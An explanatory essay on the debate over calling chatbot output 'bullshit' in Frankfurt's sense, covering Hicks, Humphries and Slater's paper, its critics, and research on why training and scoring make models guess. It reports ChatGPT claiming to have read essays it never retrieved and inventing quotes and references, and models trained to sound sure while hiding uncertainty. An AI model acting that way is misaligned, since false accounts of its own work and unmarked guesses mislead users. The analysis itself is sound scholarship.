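# Treating chatbots as concerned with truth: does it lead people to accept bullshit and devalue meaning?

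## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

"ChatGPT is bullshit", a paper by the University of Glasgow philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, appeared in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* in June 2024. It is about chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which let people converse with a large language model. A large language model is a program that engineers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer requests. Chatbots sometimes present false or invented statements as fact, and most people call these "hallucinations". Hicks, Humphries and Slater think the name is wrong and does harm. They argue that chatbots produce all their text, true and false alike, without concern for truth, and that the right word for such text is "bullshit", in a sense that goes back to the American philosopher Harry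 Frankfurt.

Most of the paper defends that label, and the three authors explain why it should matter in a single sentence. If we treat chatbots "as being in any way concerned with truth", they write, or speak as if chatbots make mistakes or suffer hallucinations "in pursuit of true claims", then "we risk exactly this acceptance of bullshit, and this squandering of meaning". That sentence connects how a program works to the words people use for it and to public regard for truth, and no one kind of evidence could support all of that. The word "this" refers to a remark by Frankfurt that the authors have just quoted, so the argument is hard to follow without him.

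### Frankfurt on lying and bullshit

Frankfurt published his essay on bullshit in 1986, and it became a bestselling small book in 2005. A twentieth-anniversary edition, which prompted Prospect's *It's all bullshit* (2025), adds his reply to a critic as a postscript. The essay's central distinction is between the bullshitter and the liar.

Suppose someone looking for a flat asks a letting agent whether the street is quiet at night. An agent who knows about the nightclub on the corner and answers "yes, very quiet" is lying. An agent who has never been there after five in the afternoon and doesn't know, but gives the same answer because flats on quiet streets let faster, is bullshitting. The answer would be bullshit even if the street were silent all night, because the agent would have given it either way. Frankfurt, in *On Bullshit*, compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which can be an exact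 copy of the original and still be fake because of how it was made.

Frankfurt argued that "bullshit is a greater enemy of the truth than lies are". His reason is that liars have to keep track of the truth, even if only to lead others away from it. To lie at all, a person must have a view about what is true, and to lie well, the person must fit the falsehood to the facts around it. The bullshitter "pays no attention to it at all", and so does not even oppose the truth.

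In the essay, Frankfurt describes damage that falls first on the bullshitter. People who say whatever suits them may gradually lose the habit of attending to how things are, a habit that lying does not threaten in the same way. In 2002, replying to the philosopher G. A. Cohen, he described a wider harm. He wrote that civilised life and its institutions depend on respect for the distinction between true and false, and that when bullshit spreads and people frivolously accept it as harmless, "an indispensable human treasure is squandered". Hicks, Humphries and Slater quote this remark. The treasure Frankfurt refers to is respect for that distinction, but they substitute the word "meaning" without explaining why.

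Frankfurt was less clear about whether bullshit requires an intention to mislead. In some places he says its essence is mere indifference to how things are, and in others that the bullshitter always "misrepresents what he is up to". His Fourth of July orator fits both descriptions. The man talks grandly about the Founding Fathers, does not care what anyone believes about them, and wants the crowd to take him for a patriot. Another of Frankfurt's examples fits only the first description. Fania Pascal, a friend of Ludwig Wittgenstein, had just had her tonsils out and told him she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein was disgusted because she had no idea how such a dog feels. Perhaps she spoke without regard to accuracy, but it is hard to believe that she was hiding anything from him.

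The Glasgow authors deal with this by splitting the concept:

- **Bullshit** in general is any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth.
- **Hard bullshit** is bullshit that the speaker produces with the intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to.
- **Soft bullshit** is bullshit without that intention.

The orator's speech is then hard bullshit, and Pascal's remark is soft. They suggest that much advertising is soft bullshit too. For example, the people behind the Marlboro campaigns hardly pretended to believe that smokers are as brave as cowboys.

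The distinction matters because only something with intentions can produce hard bullshit, and whether chatbots have intentions is contested. Soft bullshit seems to require less. Hicks, Humphries and Slater are confident that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, and they argue more tentatively that it may produce the hard kind, since its designers built it to pass for an ordinary partner in conversation. Cohen had offered a definition that avoids the question of intentions. According to Prospect's account of the dispute, he thought the speaker's state of mind was irrelevant and counted a text as bullshit if nobody could make it clear. A program could certainly produce such text, but most chatbot prose is too clear to meet Cohen's definition. Hicks, Humphries and Slater use Frankfurt's definition, so they need to explain what indifference could be in something that may have no attitudes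 at all.

### How chatbots produce text, and what people read into it

Hicks, Humphries and Slater start with how the programs work. During training, a language model predicts the next word across an enormous body of text, mostly from the internet, and after each prediction an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct word likelier. Each word acquires a vector, a list of numbers that places it near words used in similar contexts. When a user types a request, the model combines the vectors of all the words so far, computes a probability for each possible next word (strictly, each "token", which may be part of a word), adds one of the likelier candidates to the text and repeats the cycle. A setting called the temperature controls how often it selects something other than the likeliest candidate. A higher temperature makes the text more varied and, they add,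 more often false. Engineers also train the model on human judgements of its answers. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) describes the resulting chatbot as drawing on both patterns in text and a model of what users prefer. Many chatbots can also consult a search engine or a database, but Hicks, Humphries and Slater do not think this changes their basic account, because the model still writes its query and reports the result by predicting likely text. A true sentence may well be likelier than a false one, but on their account the model still produces it because it is likely.

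Users don't see this machinery. They see fluent sentences, many in the first person, and they tend to anthropomorphise, or attribute human traits such as beliefs, aims or perception to something that is not human. When people do this with computers, it is called the ELIZA effect, after a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. ELIZA used keywords and templates. Weizenbaum (1966) explains in *ELIZA* that a rule could turn any sentence of the form "I am BLAH" into "How long have you been BLAH". His best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can seem to know nothing about the world without arousing suspicion. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a purpose in asking. People who typed to ELIZA made the same assumption and supplied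 the background knowledge and insight themselves. Weizenbaum reported that some of them were very hard to convince that the program was not human.

Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues from Weizenbaum's papers that Weizenbaum never set out to build a chatbot. He wanted a platform for studying how people interpret machines, and he worried about how readily they misinterpret them. His worry was partly about people believing machines. In a passage of the 1966 paper that *How ELIZA's Success Revealed the Pitfalls of Machine Credibility* reproduces, he observed that a program can easily create an illusion of understanding, and hence perhaps of "judgment deserving of credibility", and added that "a certain danger lurks there". The Glasgow argument depends on the same step from seeming to understand to being believed.

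Definitions of the effect differ, and the differences matter to the argument. *AI Narrative Breakdown* defines it broadly, as people attributing intelligence or consciousness to systems that imitate human behaviour well enough (*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026)).

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described the Eliza effect more narrowly. In extracts from his essay collected by Harkness (2017) in *The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers Review*, it is a readiness to read "far more understanding than is warranted" into strings of symbols that a computer has put together. This narrower version matters here because people can suppose that a chatbot has read a document without thinking it is conscious.

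In 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose which of her essays to send to a literary agent, and asked how it would know which were strongest. It replied that it would know "by reading them", as an editor would. It then praised essays it had not retrieved and quoted lines she had not written. Stone and Stojnić, who analyse the exchange, think the plain meaning of such replies encourages users to misunderstand what the system can do. If they are right, the impression that a chatbot cares about getting things right comes partly from the chatbot's own text, and not only from journalists and engineers who talk about hallucinations. Commentators could not remove that impression entirely by changing their vocabulary.

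### The four steps

With these pieces in place, the argument behind the sentence about squandered meaning runs as follows.

1. Chatbots produce text without concern for whether it is true.
2. Words such as "hallucination" and "mistake" suggest the opposite, namely that a chatbot is trying to state the facts and sometimes fails.
3. People who take up this suggestion check chatbot text less than they should.
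4. When people accept such text, their regard for truth weakens, and so does the value of saying something.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater do not number their steps, and they never quite state the step about checking. They come closest when they warn that calling chatbots' errors "hallucinations" encourages the wrong attitude even to their true answers. But the argument needs a step like it, because otherwise the way people talk about chatbots could not affect what they accept.

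The Glasgow paper argues at length that chatbots are indifferent to truth, using the account of text prediction above and a short proof meant to hold whether or not a chatbot has intentions. Others had reached much the same view earlier. In April 2023, the biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu applied Frankfurt's concept to language models in Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't 'Hallucinating.' It's Bullshitting*. They attributed the necessary intent to the designers, who build systems to impress without taking care that the output is true. When the linguist Mark Liberman posted the Glasgow abstract on his blog, in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, several readers replied that people had been saying this for more than a year. Liberman's own phrase was "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy". The Glasgow paper mainly added the distinction between soft and hard bullshit, which lets people apply the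 word to chatbots without first settling whether they have minds.

The claim about words is also properly defended, at least for "hallucination". A person who hallucinates has senses that normally work but have gone wrong this once. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, the popular version of the argument in Scientific American, gives the example of Macbeth, who sees a dagger that is not there but does not usually see daggers floating about. A chatbot has no senses to go wrong, and the same process produces its true and false answers. The authors reject the rival term "confabulation" on similar grounds. They say much less about "mistake", and they use the word themselves in their conclusion: "Calling their mistakes 'hallucinations' isn't harmless". Presumably they object to it only where it implies a failed attempt at truth.

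They offer very little evidence for the claim that people check less. They state that investors, policymakers and the public rely on metaphors more than on technical knowledge when deciding how to treat these machines. This is plausible, but they cite no experiment in which the word "hallucination" made anyone less careful. They mention the lawyer who in 2023 filed a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer certainly failed to check, but nothing in their account connects this with anything the lawyer had heard chatbots called. In Scientific American they add the examples of drivers whom the phrase "self driving" lulled into a false sense of security, and a Google employee who came to believe that a chatbot was sentient. The drivers are the better parallel because a name may have made them relax, though the example comes from another technology.

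The last step rests almost entirely on Frankfurt's authority, but he used "acceptance" in a different sense. He was complaining about people who tolerate bullshit because they think it harmless. A reader misled by talk of hallucinations takes a chatbot's statement for an honest report and believes it. That reader may care a good deal about truth and simply be wrong about the source. Believing bullshit unawares may eventually wear down respect for truth, but that would need its own argument, and the authors don't give one. They say only that Frankfurt's dangers "seem to manifest" whether or not anyone intends to deceive. The harm Frankfurt described in 1986, losing the habit of attending to the facts, also doesn't carry over directly, since a program has no such habit to lose. The students and professionals who pass on a chatbot's text unread do have that habit, and his warning may apply to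 them as it stands.

A separate claim often accompanies these four, that companies selling chatbots profit when people think the chatbots pursue truth. The argument does not depend on this claim, because readers could be misled even if nobody profited. The Glasgow authors come close to the claim but do not make it. They write that the word "hallucination" feeds "overblown hype" among enthusiasts for the technology and, citing the journalist Benj Edwards, that it lets a model's creators blame the model for faulty output. Hofstadter had made a similar charge against researchers, himself included. In the essay that Harkness excerpts, he wrote that they want to boast about their programs but cannot get away with outright anthropomorphism, so they settle for descriptions vague enough to let readers overestimate the achievement, which benefits the researchers.

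Hicks, Humphries and Slater also argue that misleading words give the public and policymakers a false picture of how the technology works, and may cause needless alarm as well as hype. The words may also lead engineers to try the wrong fixes. If engineers think a chatbot is misperceiving its sources, the obvious fix is to connect it to better ones, and Hicks, Humphries and Slater thought in 2024 that attempts to do so had largely failed. They expect the words to mislead specialists in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, in a similar way. In Scientific American, they warn that if people treat the programs as agents, blame may shift away from the programmers and users when something goes wrong, for instance in health care.

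## Can a chatbot be indifferent to truth?

People who are indifferent to something could usually have cared about it. For example, a letting agent who calls a street quiet without knowing it could have gone there one evening and listened. Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot could care about anything, and Hicks, Humphries and Slater try to show that chatbots are indifferent to truth without settling that question.

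### The argument by cases

If ChatGPT has no intentions, they argue, then trivially it does not intend to convey truths, and they infer that it is indifferent to whether its sentences are true. If it does have intentions, they think its design is the best guide to them. OpenAI designed it to produce text that readers cannot tell from human writing, so it would aim to be convincing rather than accurate. They argue that being right more often than chance would not change this, because many human bullshitters manage that too. Good bullshit often contains some truth, which helps it convince people, but the bullshitter still doesn't care which parts are true.

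The paper concludes that ChatGPT is a soft bullshitter whether or not it has intentions, which is slightly more than the paper shows. By the paper's own definition, soft bullshit excludes any intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to. A chatbot with intentions might have that one too, and the paper later argues that ChatGPT may. So if chatbots have intentions, the argument shows only that ChatGPT is a bullshitter of one kind or the other. This matters little, because the paper's wider case needs only the general label.

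The supposition that chatbots have no intentions raises more problems. A rock has no intentions either, and the authors say it would be absurd to call rocks bullshitters. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text. Most philosophers agree that its sentences mean something, and it seems to perform speech acts, such as telling and advising, independently of its users and designers. A book can contain bullshit, but a person wrote it. Pens and dictionaries aren't bullshitters because nobody designed them to make bullshit succeed, whereas ChatGPT's function, according to the authors, is to make its statements seem true.

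They test this on a student who hands in an essay that ChatGPT wrote. The student is certainly bullshitting, since the point is only to convince a marker that an attentive person wrote the essay. A weak student might use a thesaurus in a similar way, to find long words to copy. But ChatGPT does more than a thesaurus or a pen, because it composes the essay rather than writing only what the student directs, and the student even relies on it to stick to the subject. They conclude that ChatGPT is more than a tool and less than a bullshitting human, and they call it a "bullshit machine".

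This answers the objection about rocks, but it makes the argument depend on what a system was built to do. A departure board at a railway station displays meaningful sentences, such as "The 10.15 to Leeds is running nine minutes late", without anyone dictating them, and it cares about trains no more than a rock does. Yet nobody would call it a bullshitter. On this account, the difference must be that engineers built the board to report train times and built ChatGPT to sound convincing. A lack of intentions is therefore not enough to make something a bullshitter. Whether or not chatbots have minds, the charge requires that people built and trained them to sound convincing, which could be true of one system and false of another.

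### The case for hard bullshit

Hard bullshit requires something that works like an intention to mislead people "about the nature of the enterprise", as Humphries puts it in the recording *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" offers two ways of finding such an intention in ChatGPT, one of which appeals to its function. The paper compares ChatGPT's training to artificial selection, and some philosophers of mind hold that selection gives things a directedness much like that of intentions. For instance, a heart is for pumping blood, although nobody intended it to be. According to the paper, training selected ChatGPT for its ability to pass as an ordinary partner in conversation.

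They also appeal to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and wants because doing so helps to predict its behaviour. People do this when they say that a chess computer wants to protect its queen. The stance is tempting with ChatGPT because the details of how it works came from machine learning, not from a human designer. They argue that people who suppose ChatGPT wants to convey the truth will predict its behaviour badly, that those who suppose it hallucinates will try to correct its inputs with little success, and that those who take it to be making up whatever sounds about right will foresee its errors better.

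But taking the intentional stance means attributing whichever beliefs and desires best predict behaviour, and for a chatbot those depend on the question it is asked. If someone asks for the capital of France, the easiest way to predict the answer is to suppose that the chatbot wants to get it right. That supposition may not predict the answer if someone asks about an event that never happened.

Arguments from a chatbot's function are no stronger. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, distinguishes several philosophical models of function, drawing on Larry Wright and others. On Wright's account, roughly, a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT running partly because people find its answers useful, and many answers are useful only if they are true. By that standard, accuracy could be as much a part of ChatGPT's function as sounding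 human.

The deception described in "ChatGPT is bullshit" also differs from the one Frankfurt describes. In a passage that Language Log reproduces, Frankfurt's bullshitter hides his lack of interest in whether his statements are true. ChatGPT, according to the paper, tries to seem like a being with intentions and beliefs. A user who knows that it is a program is not deceived in that way, but may still take its answers for honest reports. The paper concedes that this part of its case depends on controversial views about mind and meaning. It argues that even if the program intends nothing, somebody "along the line" is trying to deceive the reader, and it considers this enough to justify calling the output hard bullshit.

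### Can a program say anything?

The philosopher Sarah Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, grants for the sake of argument that lacking any attitude to truth amounts to indifference. But she argues that bullshitters are indifferent to the truth of what they say, so they have to say something, and on the standard view that takes the right kind of intention. Wind in the trees may sound like "shhh", and stones on a beach may happen to form the word "hi", but neither the wind nor the stones have said anything. On this view, if chatbots such as ChatGPT have no intentions, they don't say anything either, so they can't be bullshitters.

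Hicks, Humphries and Slater partly anticipate this in a footnote, where they suggest that even if chatbot output were strictly meaningless, people could still talk as if it expressed propositions, a view philosophers call fictionalism about chatbots. That may be a sensible way to talk, but the bullshit would then seem to be part of the fiction too.

*Chatbot apologies* (2025) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same premise, that chatbots cannot make genuine assertions. According to the paper, this premise fits well with calling their output bullshit, presumably because the output looks like assertion although nobody is asserting anything, much as Frankfurt's counterfeit looks like the real thing. But the paper also limits the charge. Nobody expects an apology to track the truth as an assertion should, so it makes no sense to condemn a chatbot's "I'm sorry" for indifference to truth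 in Frankfurt's exact sense. The same must be true of a poem or a question, so the charge covers, at most, text that readers would take as factual.

Fisher's own solution keeps the comparison with human bullshitters but does not require the system to have a mind. Fisher defines "mindless bullshitting" as responding to a prompt that seeks facts with content whose truth the system has not assessed. The system need only issue a meaningful sentence, not say something in the full sense. It also does not need attitudes, because the definition replaces caring about truth with having a procedure for checking it. Stories that users request do not count, because those prompts do not seek facts.

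In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. She knew of no such event. ChatGPT described how Major visited the countryside in the summer of 1992, lost his footing near the water's edge with photographers close by, and climbed out soaked "with a good-natured smile on his face". In November she gave it exactly the same prompt, and it answered that there was no widely known or documented incident like this, suggested she might be misremembering, and asked for details.

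Fisher admits in a footnote that ChatGPT probably had not begun to check its answers, although it looked as if it had, since other users still got false accounts with the same or similar prompts. Her definition depends on whether an assessment took place, which a single sensible answer cannot show. ChatGPT chooses among likely words partly at random, so the same process may have produced both the invention and the denial.

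Fisher describes several ways to end mindless bullshitting. A system could check its draft against material online before releasing it, and delete or flag whatever looks wrong. It could pass a factual question to other software, as ChatGPT did when it sent questions to Wolfram|Alpha, which can compute the distance between two cities from their coordinates. Or it could report a statement retrieved from an outside source. The source might be poor and the answer false, but the system wouldn't be bullshitting, just as people who trust a bad newspaper are misinformed but aren't bullshitting when they repeat what they read. Fisher even imagines a system that assesses its answers and releases only the false ones, which would resemble a liar rather than a bullshitter.

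The Glasgow authors see no such break, because they think a model that consults other software is still only predicting likely text. The disagreement is over whether a check counts as an assessment when a language model carries it out. In one method Fisher discusses, other models check whether the first model's claims appear in reference texts. Fisher's position is stronger, because a tool can check something without caring about it. A spell-checker does this with spelling, and its users need to know how often it misses a mistake.

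Fisher's definition also has an awkward consequence, because it treats all unconstrained word prediction as bullshitting, even when training has made the right answer likely. A person who answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France doesn't look it up, but nobody calls the answer bullshit, because the person learned it long ago. Training likewise made "Paris" the likely word for the model, largely because people who knew the answer had written it down. If earlier learning counts as assessment for people, it is not obvious why it should never count for a program.

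*The Polite Liar* (2025) locates indifference to truth in how chatbots are trained. Engineers train them partly on human preferences, and the paper argues that people reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which indicates whether an answer is true. It calls the result "structural indifference", which requires neither a speaker nor an intention. But the argument assumes that the people who judge the answers do not favour correct ones, which is a factual claim. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) goes further and treats indifference to truth as something researchers can measure.

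### The compass and the actor

A compass helps a walker find north by following the Earth's magnetic field, although it has no interest in where north is. Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, thinks that chatbots can track truth in the same indirect way. After "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and", the most probable next word also makes the sentence true, so Routledge finds it misleading to call the model indifferent to truth.

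Hicks, Humphries and Slater answered in their original paper that a bullshitter can be right more often than chance and still not care. That is correct about people, but the compass shows that "indifferent to truth" is ambiguous. It can describe an attitude, or it can describe statements that would have been the same whatever the facts were. The letting agent is indifferent in both senses, because the agent doesn't care whether the street is quiet and says "very quiet" either way. A compass has no attitude to north, but its needle still points north when the walker turns round. If a device cannot care about anything, users learn nothing from the fact that it doesn't care about truth, and it is more useful to find out how far its output varies with the facts.

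Indirect tracking can be inaccurate. A compass, for example, points only roughly to geographic north, because the magnetic pole is somewhere else. When a language model writes from what it learned in training, it follows what people have written, and Routledge accepts that its accuracy depends on the quality of the training data and of later adjustments. Where many people have written accurately about a subject, the likely word will usually be the true one. There was presumably nothing written about Major and the pond for ChatGPT to follow, so it followed the wording of the question.

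Routledge's other objection is that chatbots have no ulterior motive. He argues that Frankfurt's complaint was a moral one about people who pursue such a motive without regard for the truth, and that the concept of bullshit collapses without it. Someone rehearsing a play or singing a song is indifferent to whether the words are true, but is hardly bullshitting.

These examples don't quite support his argument. Actors aren't telling the audience anything, and the audience knows it, which is enough to explain why their lines are not bullshit. But a chatbot's reply to a factual question does seem to tell the user something. Frankfurt also used Fania Pascal's remark that she felt like a run-over dog as an example of bullshit, though she had no evident motive beyond complaining about how ill she felt. Routledge's point is a stronger objection to giving the word "bullshit" its usual moral weight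 when describing chatbots. People resent the letting agent for wanting the commission more than the truth, and that resentment would make little sense towards a program that wants nothing.

Gorrieri (2024), in *Is ChatGPT Full of Bullshit?*, counts something as bullshit if its producer disregards truth, does not openly say so, and serves an ulterior motive. She argues that ChatGPT meets the last condition because OpenAI made it with the underlying goal of keeping users in the chat. This attributes the disregard for truth to the program and the motive to the company. Frankfurt's view leaves some room for such a division, since he held that bullshit remains bullshit when somebody repeats it innocently, as long as its originator did not care whether it was true. But nobody at OpenAI originated the sentence about Major's smile. The motive also does not establish the disregard, because a company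 that wants to keep its users may therefore want its chatbot's answers to be right.

### Judging the text instead

In 2025 the philosophers David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan proposed judging a chatbot's output rather than the process that produces it. Wyatt (2026) sets out their reasons in a conference talk, *Output first*. They argue that models tuned for correctness appear to track truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it, but that some of their answers are still bullshit because they are false, exaggerated or damningly shallow. They also object that comparing a chatbot to a human bullshitter, who at least could care about truth, makes the chatbot seem too human. They want an account that classes only some answers as bullshit. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject the word "bullshit" even as a metaphor.

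Wyatt illustrates this last point with two cases. In one, he asks ChatGPT for five articles on deflationary theories of truth from the past ten years. The list looks right, but a search shows that none of the articles exists. In the other, he gives a draft of his own paper to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and asks it to respond like a hard-headed referee for the journal *Mind*. The report identifies significant flaws he had not noticed, and he uses it to improve the paper. Hicks, Humphries and Slater's view implies that both answers are bullshit, but most people would use the word only for the invented articles.

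Gunkel and Coghlan did not work out a definition, so Wyatt supplies one, simplifying an account by Florian Cova. In Cova's example, a visitor to a pompous restaurant in Nice picks a menu item at random and asks what it is. The waiter says it is the "Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence", and sardines in oil arrive. Diners who know such menus could have guessed this, so the name does indicate what the dish is. Cova still considers it bullshit because it seems to offer much more than a minimally competent person would find in it on a closer look. Wyatt proposes that an assertion someone offers as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if and only if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. By this definition, the invented references are bullshit to a person who wants to find articles, while the referee report is not, because it helps to improve the draft.

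Wyatt then defines bullshitting as carrying out a process that produces bullshit more often than not. By this definition, chatbots bullshit in some settings but not in others. He imagines asking two models what year Sally Hemings was born. The first is disposed to produce bullshit because it was trained only on recent medical articles and trained to always give a direct answer. The second is not, because it was trained extensively on early American history and answers only when it has the information.

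The definition matches the way people talk about a useful report, but it loses the distinction that interested Frankfurt. If a conscientious librarian misremembers a title and sends a reader after a book that doesn't exist, the honest mistake counts as bullshit because it furthers none of the reader's aims. The letting agent who calls the street quiet without knowing, and happens to be right, has helped the tenant, so the claim doesn't count as bullshit. The definition also can't help people decide which answers to check, because they can apply it only after checking. In Wyatt's example, the user found out that the references were bullshit by searching for them.

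Wyatt concedes that Gunkel and Coghlan's reasons are not decisive, because a more sophisticated account of the process might also be selective. Fisher's account is arguably an example, since it classes only the answers that a system has not checked as bullshit.

### What becomes of a true answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what year John Major became prime minister, and it correctly and usefully answers "1990". The accounts lead to different conclusions about this answer.

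| Account | What makes text bullshit | Is the correct answer bullshit? |
|---|---|---|
| Hicks, Humphries and Slater | Its producer is indifferent to truth | Yes |
| Fisher | The system answers a factual question without assessing the answer | Yes, unless the system checked it |
| Gorrieri | Its producer disregards truth, does not say so, and serves an ulterior motive | Yes |
| Wyatt | It furthers none of the inquiry's aims | No |
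| Routledge | Its producer pursues an ulterior motive without regard for truth | No |

Some critics talk past Hicks, Humphries and Slater. Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, works from Frankfurt's account and thinks that others have concluded too quickly that language models bullshit. Routledge complains that Tigard, Fisher, and Gunkel and Coghlan either fail to meet the argument on its own terms or do so only in part. This complaint has some merit. Wyatt, for example, avoids calling a correct answer bullshit by changing what the word means, but Hicks, Humphries and Slater could accept that the answer is useful and still call it bullshit in their sense. They do not seem to have published a reply to any of these critics. Their article in Scientific American came out before most of the criticism and restates the original case.

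The first step of their argument was that chatbots produce text without concern for whether it is true. None of these critics argues that chatbots care about truth, so the claim stands if it is about attitudes. But a departure board doesn't care about truth either, and that is no reason to distrust it. If the claim is about how chatbots work, only the Glasgow authors and Gorrieri accept it in full. Fisher accepts it only for unchecked answers, so it applies to less of what chatbots produce as more of them look things up before replying. Routledge rejects it, and on an output-based account like Wyatt's it no longer matters.

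The later steps concern people who check chatbot text too little, and how much they should check depends on how reliably the answers match the facts. A user who asks when Major took office and then about his fall into a pond may get two equally confident replies. Knowing whether the chatbot has intentions would not help that user decide which reply to check.

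## Do training and testing make chatbots' answers track the truth?

Hicks, Humphries and Slater thought engineers had designed ChatGPT to sound convincing, and they inferred that this was its aim. But engineers train a chatbot in several stages, and each stage rewards something different. If some of them reward true answers, the finished chatbot may track the truth fairly well, whether or not it has a mind that could care about truth.

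### What each stage of training rewards

The first stage, pretraining, teaches the model to predict text by moving its probabilities towards the patterns in its training text, so the model will repeat some falsehoods that people have written down. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining leads to errors even if every sentence in the training text is true.

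Their proof compares producing statements with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do the judging, because one can count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that rarely produced errors would therefore be a good judge, so where judging is hard, the model must produce errors too. If the judge faces valid statements and errors in equal numbers, the relation is roughly:

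error rate in producing statements ≥ 2 × error rate in judging them

The exact version subtracts the ratio of valid statements to possible errors and a measure of how poorly calibrated the model's probabilities are, both of which are usually small.

Spelling follows patterns, so a model learns to tell "greetings" from "greatings" and seldom misspells anything. But birthdays follow no pattern, so if the training text gives somebody's birthday only once, nothing else in it helps the model tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, since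 his birthday is in the autumn.

Pretraining therefore makes chatbots' answers track the truth unevenly, as Routledge's comparison with a compass suggests. When hardly anyone has written about a fact, pretraining makes an answer likely only because it has the right form, such as a day and a month.

This doesn't mean that a model has to state falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, although it would be useless at predicting text. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) summarises a separate proof that every computable model will hallucinate. For any given model, the proof constructs a set of correct answers that differs from the model's output on at least one question. But it assumes that each question has a single correct output, so it counts "I don't know" as a hallucination.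 The proof shows that no program can answer every question correctly, but it doesn't rule out a program that declines the questions it would get wrong.

In the next stage, engineers train the model on people's ratings of its answers. Bentley DeVilling argues in *The Polite Liar* that raters mark down answers that admit ignorance, so models learn to sound sure. He does not measure how raters behave. He distinguishes sounding sure from calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and how often it is right. Suppose a model gives each of 50 answers a 70% chance of being right, and 35 of them are right. Its probabilities match its results, but if it words every answer as "The answer is X", its readers get 15 wrong answers without any warning. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training on ratings has made models repeat fewer common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Presumably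 raters reward truth when they can recognise it, and the problem arises when they can't.

For mathematics and programming, engineers can replace the rater with an automatic check. The model attempts a problem many times, a program compares each result with the known solution or runs the code, and training makes successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek trained its R1 model this way to reason step by step. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, perhaps because it processes the word in chunks such as "EEP" rather than letter by letter. R1 spells the word out, considers each letter and gets the correct answer, 1.

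This stage of training rewards correct answers directly, so DeVilling's complaint that the training signal does not encode truth no longer applies. But it rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound derivation. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 warning by Song and colleagues that reinforcement training can make models less likely to refuse questions that have no answer.

### Why guessing pays

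Kalai and colleagues trace this problem to the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns 0. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when its best answer is uncertain. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. Companies may also have commercial reasons to prefer confident answers, but this scoring would favour guessing even if they had none.

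Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, the average score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) The 30% guess now scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3, or −1.8 points on average, so the model does better to abstain.

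| Chance of being right | Average score for answering, no penalty | Average score for answering, t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −1.8 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Santosh Vempala, one of the four authors, said in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that later training could in principle remove hallucinations entirely. OpenAI, where the other three worked, accepts in its own summary, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), that standard training and testing reward guessing.

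One test that penalises errors is AA-Omniscience, which asks models for facts from many fields. It deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one, and deducts nothing for declining to answer. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. In the latest ranking from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68%, but came third with 46 points. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 54.

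If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 got about 22% wrong and declined to answer about 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon was not among the top three for correct answers, so it got at most 66% right and therefore at most 12% wrong. Which model ranked best depended on the scoring rule, as Kalai and colleagues would predict.

Their comparison of models to students who bluff in exams fits Frankfurt's account only in part. A student who guesses that a treaty dates from 1648 wants to be right and would change the answer on remembering something better, but hides how unsure the guess is. The usual tests likewise reward a model for being right, but not for marking its guesses as guesses. Hiding uncertainty is a narrower fault than indifference to truth, but it can mislead a user just as badly.

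### A measure of indifference

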